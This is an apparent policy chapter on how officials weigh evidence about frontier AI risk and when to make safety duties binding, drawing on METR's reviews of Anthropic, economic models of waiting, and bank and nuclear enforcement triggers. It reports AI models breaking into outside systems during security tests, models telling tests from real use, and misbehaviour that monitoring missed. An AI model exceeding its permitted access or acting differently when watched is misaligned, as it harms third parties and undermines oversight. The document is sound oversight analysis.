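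Testers can estimate the detection rate by training models to have hidden flaws and asking a separate team, which does not know what the flaws are, to find them. If the team finds 6 out of 10 planted flaws, 60 percent is a reasonable first guess. Natural flaws may be harder to find, because the team may not know what sort of thing to look for. If an official receives a clean result without an estimated detection rate, they should ask for an estimate before relying on the result.

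A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out some of the records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as serious. The wider search is far more reassuring, although it relied on an AI model to recognise misbehaviour by related models.

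### Who has checked, and what they could see

Outside testers often see less than the developer's own staff do. Mehta proposes to measure how thoroughly people have tested a model by adding up the hours they spent on it, weighted by independence and access:

total = Σ *h* × *ι* × *α*,

where *h* is a tester's hours, *ι* is a weight for independence and *α* a weight for access. Full access to the model's internals gets an *α* of 1, and access only through the ordinary public interface gets 0.2. A fully independent team that spends 200 hours with ordinary access therefore adds 40 to the total. With full access the same work would add 200. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders, and the measure rewards effort and not discovery, since a heavily tested model may still be dangerous. But it does prevent a developer from presenting thousands of hours of shallow testing as if they were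 thorough.

Agreement between teams is the strongest evidence when the teams could have made different mistakes. In the example above, a second, independent test that detects the danger 60 percent of the time reduces the remaining chance of danger from 9.5 to about 4.2 percent. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise both as tests, the second adds no evidence.

METR has had better access than most outsiders. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. The company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It kept the right to redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration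 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the group could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. That is a legitimate concern, but without the evidence readers can't repeat METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

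The social ties do not show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and METR has published some harsh conclusions about Anthropic. Its lack of legal authority is a stronger concern. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission may hesitate to antagonize it, and loses access to the evidence if the company withdraws permission. When METR agrees with a developer, an official should therefore treat that as useful evidence but seek confirmation from a body that can legally demand the same material.

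### Predictions and remedies

People who understand a hazard should be able to predict roughly what the next model will do. Before a test, an official can ask the developer and its outside evaluators to write down the scores they expect, then compare those forecasts with the results. If the forecasts are often wrong, the forecasters' explanations of the danger are probably wrong too.

Past warnings can be checked in a similar way. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by models at the time was low, but warned that misaligned reasoning could escape Anthropic's evaluations. By March 2026 METR had pointed to minor misbehaviour in Opus 4.6 that the alignment assessment had not caught. This supports the warning only modestly, because none of the misbehaviour was severe.

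The absence of disaster is a much weaker test. In March, METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is some evidence of low risk, but a model with a one in ten chance of causing a major incident each week would still go ten weeks without one about 35 percent of the time.

Legislators who understand a danger correctly still need to know whether a safeguard works before they can decide what to require, and developers can be wrong about their own safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous requests) had left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, says the gap lasted eleven months and Anthropic had not noticed it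 earlier. The company had to revise its past assessment of the danger upward. A classifier may well be the right safeguard here, but a law that only required companies to have one would not have revealed the gap. The law would also have to require companies to test regularly whether the classifier was working.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The assessment covered its models up to July. METR gave its opinion of this assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

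The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. They described their review as relatively lightweight and had started it before METR received wider access to the company. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and details of method but none of its conclusions.

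METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

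An official who reads only the rating will see that the developer and its outside reviewer agree, but their agreement provides little basis for predicting how risky the next model will be. An engineer can correctly say that a bridge is safe for the light vehicles that now cross it without knowing whether it could bear a lorry. METR's main reason for reassurance was that the model's capabilities were limited, and frontier developers are working to make their models more capable.

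The review had its own limits, because three people reading one document cannot establish that a company lacks better evidence. Anthropic might have persuaded them by giving them more access. METR's later work on automated research suggests that access alone does not settle such questions. METR and Anthropic's own researchers both remained quite uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence, even with extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

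METR's review of the February report was similarly split. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's report alone. A company can be right about the level of risk several times in a row without showing that it knows how to measure it. Anthropic would have passed each time if a regulator had required only a correct rating, but a regulator that also required evidence for the rating would have had grounds to send the report back.

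### How much evidence to demand

Officials could cite METR's criticisms either for or against regulation and say they were basing policy on evidence. Some might conclude that the government should wait because the danger is unproven, while others might conclude that it should act because the safety is unproven.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence of risk need not be harm that has already happened. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a frontier AI safety bill. Policymakers in medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues consider the science of testing AI too immature for that standard. They would therefore also accept simulations, adversarial tests, comparisons with other industries and reasoned forecasts.

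They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as requirements to publish information about safety practices, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harmful events. They call this approach "trust but verify" and take no position on any particular bill. Bommasani and several co-authors made a similar case in the journal *Science* later in 2025.

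Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about how people use the demand for evidence. They recall that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. They also argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before or are easy to measure. A high standard of proof will therefore lead officials to systematically neglect some dangers, possibly including the most serious. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study the risks, and propose 15 regulatory goals to that end.

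Like the inquiries into failed banks, the comparison with tobacco draws only on cases that ended badly. People remember the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' requests for more research because the dangers were real. An industry facing a false alarm would make much the same request, but few people would remember it. The request alone is therefore little evidence of bad faith. The argument about skewed evidence is more convincing because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment may have been entirely reasonable, but they still kept the most informative material from the public.

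The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second edition, published in February 2026, also warned that testing models before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Waiting therefore does not reliably improve the evidence from these tests, which may become less informative as models improve unless someone works to make the tests better.

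Bommasani and colleagues and Casper and colleagues disagree less than the argument over slogans suggests. Both groups want governments to require companies to produce evidence, and they differ mainly in how suspicious they are of people who ask for more evidence. They disagree more with people who would impose no duties until harm has appeared. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has published an article titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". But when companies hold most of the evidence, an official who relies on what they volunteer cannot tell whether a lack of proof means a lack of danger.

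Officials who ask the public for evidence need to consider who is submitting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence that people submit to US agencies, distinguishes two roles. Issue advocates bring evidence that narrows the choice towards a policy they favour, while honest brokers widen the choice by bringing a range of views. Both can supply accurate facts, but ten submissions from advocates of the same policy may all rest on one study. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, show policymakers where researchers agree.

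### What each verdict permits

After working through the six questions, the official can place a hazard in one of three grades. The grade sets a limit on how specific a binding duty should be.

| Verdict | What the official has found | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Understood | Someone has tested each important step towards the harm, the tests have a known detection rate, independent teams agree, and a safeguard works | A specific rule that requires the safeguard |
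| Partly understood | The path is plausible, but some steps are untested, the tests might miss the danger, or nobody has shown that a safeguard works | A duty to produce evidence, such as running tests, reporting incidents and admitting outside evaluators |
| Poorly understood | Nobody can describe the path in any detail, or the outcomes themselves are unknown | Monitoring and research by the government, with no new duty on companies for this hazard |

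The official should grade narrow hazards, not "AI risk" as a whole. The four incidents at Anthropic show why. The company's models were taking security tests built by an outside partner and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the open internet. This part of the hazard is well understood. Testers can check whether a test environment can reach the internet before putting a model in it, and a rule could require this check every time.

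It is much less clear why the models broke into real systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. According to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later retreated from the letter. A legislature can require isolated test environments without resolving this question, because isolation helps whichever explanation is right.

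Judging by METR's reviews, misalignment in general is partly understood. There is a detailed argument about how it could lead to harm, but the tests may miss it, and METR did not find the safeguards convincing. A rule that prescribed one method of training or monitoring could lock in a method that does not work, so a duty to produce evidence would suit this hazard better. The law could require developers to estimate how often their tests detect planted flaws, show regulators the examples they withhold from the public, and let outside evaluators repeat the most important tests.

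Misuse of models to make biological weapons probably belongs in the same grade, though nearer the top. Classifiers block many dangerous requests, and testers can measure how often. It is still uncertain how much a model would improve a real group's chances of making such a weapon. The eleven-month gap is a good reason to require developers to test their filters continually and report failures, even before anyone can say how good a filter must be.

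The effects of millions of AI agents dealing with one another are still poorly understood. A government can fund experiments and ask companies what they have observed, but it would struggle to write a rule clear enough for an inspector to tell when it had been broken. If a particular harm begins to appear in those observations, the government can move that hazard up a grade and require reports about it.

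The grades concern only what people know. An official may still have to stop a model's release over a partly understood danger if the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, depending on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm from a mistake. In that case the order should be temporary and state what evidence would lift it.

Each verdict should also specify when it expires. METR agreed that the risk of misalignment was low for models from July 2026, but that judgment depended on the models' limited abilities. A verdict based on it should lapse when Anthropic trains a substantially more capable model, even if no incident has occurred.

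## Weighing the cost of early and late action

An official who only partly understands a danger still has to decide whether to make a safety duty binding. Leaving it voluntary is also a decision, because the danger continues while the official gathers evidence. A rough calculation helps show whether acting too early or too late would do more harm, and which facts the answer depends on.

### A first calculation

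Suppose frontier AI has a chance *p* each year of causing some serious harm, and the harm would cost *L*. A duty would remove a share *r* of that risk. It would cost *C* a year, including what companies spend on compliance, the regulator's budget and any benefits that users lose. The duty is worth binding now if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

If *p* is 1 percent, *L* is $500 billion and *r* is 30 percent, the duty prevents an expected loss of $1.5 billion a year, which justifies a cost of $1 billion. But if the official understands the risk poorly and the safeguard removes only 10 percent of it, the duty prevents an expected loss of only $0.5 billion a year, and society would be better off without it.

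These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones for frontier AI. With the same $500 billion loss, the expected loss prevented each year varies widely:

| Yearly chance of harm | Duty removes 10% of the risk | Duty removes 30% | Duty removes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.05 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 3% | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $9 billion |

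An official who can't estimate *p* can instead calculate how likely the harm would have to be for the duty to pay for itself, which is *C*/(*rL*). If the duty removes 30 percent of the risk, the harm would have to happen about once in 150 years, and if it removes 10 percent, about once in 50 years. People may find it easier to judge whether a danger's likelihood exceeds this threshold than to estimate its probability.

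In this example, making the duty binding when it removes only 10 percent of the risk wastes $0.5 billion a year, and leaving it voluntary when it would remove 30 percent forgoes the same amount. The official should therefore make it binding if the 30 percent figure is more likely than the 10 percent one. More generally, if acting too early costs *A* and acting too late costs *B*, the official should act once the chance that the duty is worthwhile exceeds *A*/(*A* + *B*). If acting too late cost nine times as much as acting too early, any chance above 10 percent would be enough.

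### The value of waiting

The first calculation compares acting now with never acting, but an official can usually also act later, with better information. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the option to wait has a value of its own when a decision cannot be undone.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with a government that can permanently clear a forest for farming now or wait until it knows how valuable the forest is. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it yields benefits of 320, compared with 140 from clearing it. If the forest proves less valuable, keeping it yields only 60, while clearing it still yields 140. Waiting lets the government choose the better option in either case, whereas clearing the forest now rules out keeping it later.

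A binding duty can be hard to undo too, because companies cannot recover what they have spent on it and legislatures are slow to repeal laws. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the duty in the first example removes 30 percent of the risk and a one in four chance that it removes 10 percent. A two-year study will show which is true. Over ten years, without discounting, the net gains in billions of dollars are:

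| Choice | If the duty removes 30% | If it removes 10% | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind now for ten years | +5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Study for two years, then bind only if the duty removes 30% | +4 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Bind now, and repeal after two years if it removes 10% | +5 | −1 | +3.5 |

The duty passes the first test, but waiting is better than making it binding for the full ten years. Making it binding now and repealing it if it works poorly is better than either. The case for waiting therefore depends on how hard the duty would be to undo, and a legislature can weaken that case by including an expiry date.

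The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the official's ignorance. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that the original theory assumes information arrives with time, regardless of what anyone decides. That assumption is doubtful for AI, where some safety tests are becoming less informative.

Harm can also be irreversible. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how the two effects compete. In one example, a government can spend $2 billion to stop pollution that would otherwise do $2.5 billion of damage, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.5 billion. In ten years the government will learn whether each ton does 50 percent less harm than expected or 50 percent more. Waiting to find out is better by $87 million. But if the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1 percent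 a year instead of 2 percent, its damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million.

In Pindyck's model, when the average expected harm from pollution stays the same, greater uncertainty about it strengthens the case for waiting, because the government would regret its spending more if the pollution proved harmless. Sims, another economist, notes that in environmental policy the cost of committing too soon often has a larger effect than irreversible damage. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a sufficient argument for regulating AI early.

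However, pollution in Pindyck's model builds up gradually, and the government can still act after ten years. An AI catastrophe could happen during the wait. Permanent damage would also make *L* larger. If *L* were $2,000 billion in the first example, the duty would prevent $2 billion a year in expected losses even if it removed only 10 percent of the risk. There would then be no reason to wait for the two-year study, because its results could not change the decision.

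### Collingridge's dilemma

While an official waits, the technology also becomes harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but does not know what harm it will do. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on motor cars thought the most serious problem with them was dust from untarred roads. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and their customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

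*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), shows that British AI policy has faced both sides of the dilemma between acting early and acting late. In 2016 a parliamentary committee wanted further study before regulation. Two years later a House of Lords committee judged existing rules sufficient and thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". In March 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the government still considered it premature to regulate the underlying models. The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not delivered them by July 2025. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing overseas investment may have been one reason.

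This does not show that Britain should have legislated in 2018. The Lords committee was mainly concerned with social media, bias and data protection, so a law based on its report would probably have had few provisions on agents that break into computer systems. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which for a government means duties it can amend without starting again.

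### How fast a risky technology should spread

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the value of waiting to an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology speeds up growth but may lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that adopted the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. In words, the model's rule is that a sector should adopt the technology once

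extra output per year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss if the sector cannot switch back).

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would occur if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the paper's example these start at 20, 5 and 50 percent, and their product is 0.5 percent a year. The right-hand side resembles *p* × *L* in the first calculation, except that *μ* falls as society learns.

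Society should adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Companies acting on their own adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

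These long periods depend heavily on the example chosen. The new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. Under the paper's formula, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the slower-growth version. A technology that is already much better than the alternative would justify starting earlier. The surprising result about growth also depends on the damage being large. Where the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth justifies more adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions and note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

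The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that some harms are discovered only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40 percent chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 3 in each period. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but reveals whether it is harmful. If society can then stop, the expected gain in the second period is 0.6, so the trial is worthwhile. If society cannot stop, it loses another 0.2 on average, and the trial is a mistake.

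Testers can find out in a laboratory whether an AI model helps with a cyberattack, but they may need to watch real use to see how millions of AI agents affect one another. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning, assuming that a company can expand a technology but never shrink it again. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how fast the company can expand and adjusting that limit based on its own evidence. Of the policies that achieve this result, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

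For frontier AI, limiting the scale of use would mean something like releasing a model in stages and letting more people use it as evidence of safety accumulates. The proof does not establish how high the limit should be, and it assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of use and enforce the limit. A company that has already published its model's weights cannot keep to such a limit, because anyone can copy them.

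### When the warning comes too late

Waiting for a clear warning before legislating, as many officials would prefer to do, works only if the warning arrives early enough. If it comes 12 months before the harm and a law takes 18 months to have effect, the law will be six months late. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took longer than 18 months to become enforceable after the AI Act passed. Ritchie and colleagues expected that by the time Britain passed a bill, models would have advanced at least as far as they did between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, which came out about two years apart.

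A government can shorten the delay by giving a regulator the power to act in advance. Suppose, in the first example, that 20 percent of serious harms would come with at least 18 months' warning and 80 percent with at least three months'. A new law takes 18 months to have effect, while a regulator that already has the power can act in three. Keeping that regulator ready costs $0.1 billion a year.

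| Policy | Expected loss prevented per year | Cost per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind the duty now | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Wait for a warning, then legislate | $0.3 billion | Almost nothing | $0.3 billion |
| Create the power now, use it after a warning | $1.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

On these made-up figures, a power held in reserve is the best choice. It remains better than making the duty binding now as long as more than 40 percent of serious harms give three months' warning. The table leaves out false alarms, which would impose the duty's full cost without preventing any harm. It also assumes that companies can install the safeguard within three months. If the safeguard takes a year to build, the regulator's quick order will not help, and the government should require companies to build it before any warning appears.

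### What an early error costs

An early law can lock in the wrong standard, as the American pipeline rules of July 2021 did. Older laws can cause similar problems. Ritchie and colleagues observe that few existing regulations were written with current AI in mind, so companies that train models on much of the internet must work out how data protection law applies to them.

The burden may fall hardest on small companies, which have fewer customers over whom to spread a fixed cost. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that mostly defends regulation, accepts that digital rules can impose real costs, especially on smaller firms. In 2025 the European Commission asked how it could reduce the AI Act's burden on them. This concern matters less for a duty that applies only to the most expensive models, because small firms rarely train them.

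Companies may also leave. Ritchie and colleagues consider this a real concern for Britain, whose market is small enough for a company to give up. In a survey that Abiri cites, 43 percent of British technology founders said they were thinking of moving their headquarters abroad. They may not move, however, and the survey also pointed to shortages of capital and skilled staff. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. It stayed, and later signed the EU's code of practice. Regulators in a large market can therefore discount such threats more safely than those in a small one.

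Lost benefits are probably the largest harm, and the hardest to see, because nobody can point to a medicine that a company did not develop. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible. This suggests that even the prospect of stricter law can discourage invention, although a fall in patents does not show how many useful implants patients lost. Ritchie and colleagues expect most of AI's economic value to come from its use across the economy, so a duty that delays one new model by a month may sacrifice much less value than one that keeps hospitals from using existing models.

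Finally, a binding duty may lead companies to hide information from the regulator. A developer that expects a penalty for a bad test result has a reason to run fewer tests or write less down. The evidence is indirect and mixed. Cruise's crash reports omitted that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, whereas American factories recorded more injuries once fines for poor records began. The difference may depend partly on how much a company stands to lose by being honest. A law that punishes concealment more severely than bad results gives companies less reason to conceal them.

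### What a late error costs

The most obvious cost of delay is the harm itself, which can fall on people who had no part in the decision, as when the deposit insurance fund paid for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In the first calculation, each year of delay costs *p* × *r* × *L*, which is $1.5 billion in expected harm if the safeguard works well, even though nothing happens in 99 years out of 100.

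Delay also lets risky practices become established. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even if they proved to harm learning. Ritchie and colleagues describe another kind of dependence, in which many businesses build on the same few models and a single fault can affect them all. Developers gain political influence as well. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state when it comes to investment in innovation".

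A government that waits for a disaster before it regulates may then write rules in a hurry, as the American pipeline regulator did after the Colonial attack. An accident can also turn the public against a whole technology. Ritchie and colleagues mention the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which permanently damaged trust in nuclear power in the United States. Acting too late can therefore cause some of the losses that people fear from acting too early, including years without a useful technology.

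### The case for waiting

The best argument for delaying binding rules is that a national law might restrain careful companies without making the world much safer. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution, gives three reasons. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but from outside they cannot distinguish a computer cluster training a dangerous model from one forecasting the weather. Countries tend to abandon agreements that become burdensome, and AI offers military as well as economic advantages. AI's benefits, such as better cancer diagnosis, also reach so many people that voters are unlikely to tolerate restraint for long.

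Koonin also questions the comparison with banks. A bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, which gives supervisors leverage over it, while an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model.

Koonin's first two reasons mainly concern *r*, the share of the risk a duty removes. If domestic developers create 60 percent of the risk and a duty halves their part, *r* is 30 percent. If they create only 20 percent, *r* is 10 percent and the same duty fails the test. The third reason concerns *C*, which rises with every benefit people lose.

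Koonin probably understates how much control governments have over the largest developers. Koonin says a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. That may be enough to build a capable model but not one at the frontier, where Ritchie and colleagues find that few companies have the resources to compete. Those companies also want customers in large markets. But an advance at the frontier can soon spread to developers elsewhere, so a safeguard at the leading companies may provide safety for only a limited time.

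Koonin opposes requiring approval before release, but would make frontier developers in the United States keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body. Koonin also sees merit in examiners who could require a company to fix a problem before it becomes a crisis, but warns that even record-keeping can turn into "compliance theater" if the law is badly designed. The argument is therefore much stronger against requiring a licence to release models than against requiring developers to report on them.

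### The argument from China

Many American politicians and companies add that any delay will help China. On this view, a duty has a higher *C* because it could lose the United States its lead in a technology with military uses, on top of compliance costs and lost products. If the country that takes the lead is less careful, the duty could also increase the risk, making *r* negative.

Abiri replies that the argument works only if a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead, safety rules would slow it down substantially, and winning would bring more security than rushing takes away.

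Abiri counters the first with a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

However, a small lead can also support the opposite conclusion, because a rule that delays a country by a few months could erase a lead of a few months. Abiri responds that a brief lead matters little unless it brings a decisive advantage, but accepts that racing might be rational if it does. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a country could do with a few months' lead, which cannot be determined by comparing chatbots. The figures are also nearly two years old.

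Abiri's evidence on the second point is stronger on China itself. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before a model's public release. Regulators delayed the release of a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu for about six months while they completed its assessment. China did drop a plan for stricter, general licensing, so its government also worries about speed, but American developers are not competing with an unregulated industry.

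Other examples in the article show less than Abiri claims. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and deadlines. This shows that a government can speed up a slow review, but not that companies develop drugs faster with a review than without one. An AI law should therefore fund the regulator and give it deadlines, which would reduce *C*.

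On the third point, Abiri argues that racing without safeguards makes cyberattacks easier, spreads knowledge of biological weapons and encourages countries to deploy systems they cannot control. If so, the race raises *p*, and a government that gives up safeguards to win it may become less secure. This is plausible, but it is a forecast, and a country that slows down alone is still exposed to whatever its rivals build.

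### The case for acting now

The case for acting now is strongest when the harm would be permanent and might come with little warning, and the requirement is easy to reverse. If the requirement proves premature, companies will have complied with it for a few years, whereas the harm from acting too late may be impossible to undo. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies left alone move too fast because others bear part of the damage. Even Britain's cautious government wrote in February 2024 that it expected every country to eventually want binding requirements for the most capable systems. If that is right, the main question is when to act, and a government that starts early has more time to correct its mistakes.

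Supporters of early action mostly argue that *p* and *L* are larger than their opponents think. They may also argue that *C* is small, since a reporting duty costs far less than a ban. They tend to say less about *r*. This matters because a safeguard that does nothing is unjustified however large the possible loss, yet if *L* is large enough, assuming even a tiny *r* will make almost any duty pass the test. Officials who are told that a catastrophe would be unbearable should therefore ask how much of the risk the proposed duty would remove, and what evidence supports that estimate.

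## Choosing the signals that trigger enforcement

An official who knows which error would do more harm still has to recognise when to act. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had 31 open findings but no rule for how many should prompt action. A trigger sets that rule in advance. American banking and nuclear regulators have used triggers for decades, and several proposals for AI follow the same principle.

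### Capital ratios in American banking

The capital thresholds that Silicon Valley Bank never crossed belong to a system called prompt corrective action, which Congress created after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of the agency's enforcement manual, describes five categories based on several ratios. One is the risk-based ratio, which divides capital by the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. Another, the leverage ratio, counts all assets alike.

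| Category | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Risk-based ratio of at least 10% and leverage ratio of at least 5% | Normal supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% and 4% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% or below 4% | No dividends; a plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% or below 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and at least one further measure, such as raising new capital or replacing managers |
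| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure or another agreed solution, usually within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has $1,000 million in assets and $45 million in capital, so its leverage ratio is 4.5 percent. It writes off $8 million in bad loans, and the ratio falls to 3.7 percent. The bank is now undercapitalised even if it passes every other test. It must stop paying dividends at once and start work on its plan, and nobody has to prove that its managers were careless. If it loses another $10 million, the ratio falls to 2.7 percent and the next set of measures applies in the same way.

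When a bank falls into the lowest capital category, the supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, or to get the FDIC's agreement to a better alternative, according to the FDIC's *Comparison of Prompt Corrective Actions*. The supervisor can extend this period in some circumstances. The bank's parent company must guarantee the bank's plan to restore its capital until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, for four quarters in a row.

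Supervisors keep some discretion, mostly to be stricter. Even when a bank's capital ratios are good, the FDIC can move it down one category if it is in an unsafe condition or has not corrected a poor rating for its management or liquidity. The bank normally gets 14 days to respond. This power partly offsets the weakness of relying on capital, but only if supervisors are willing to use it.

The rule has a mixed record. GAO found that it had not prevented losses to the deposit insurance fund after 2008, as American Banker's *GAO: Regulators' Response System Needs to be Fixed* reported. The losses might have been larger without the rule, but it relies mainly on capital, which deteriorates late in a bank's decline.

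### Coloured findings at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot reduce a reactor's safety to a few ratios, so it grades each problem by colour. Green means very low safety significance, white low, yellow moderate and red high. Operators also report performance figures, which receive colours in the same way. The colours place the plant in a column of the action matrix, which NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out:

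| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Ordinary inspections |
| 2 | Other white results | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader extra inspection; the regional head meets senior managers |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | An in-depth inspection, and a letter recording what the operator has promised to fix |
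| 5 | The NRC has lost reasonable assurance that the operator can protect the public | A shutdown order |

The letter is the only regulatory action the NRC must take in column 4. Staff have to consider stronger ones, including a shutdown, but can decide against them. A plant leaves column 4 only after inspectors confirm that it kept the promises in the letter, even if they closed the original findings earlier. The NRC can continue some of the extra oversight for up to two years after that.

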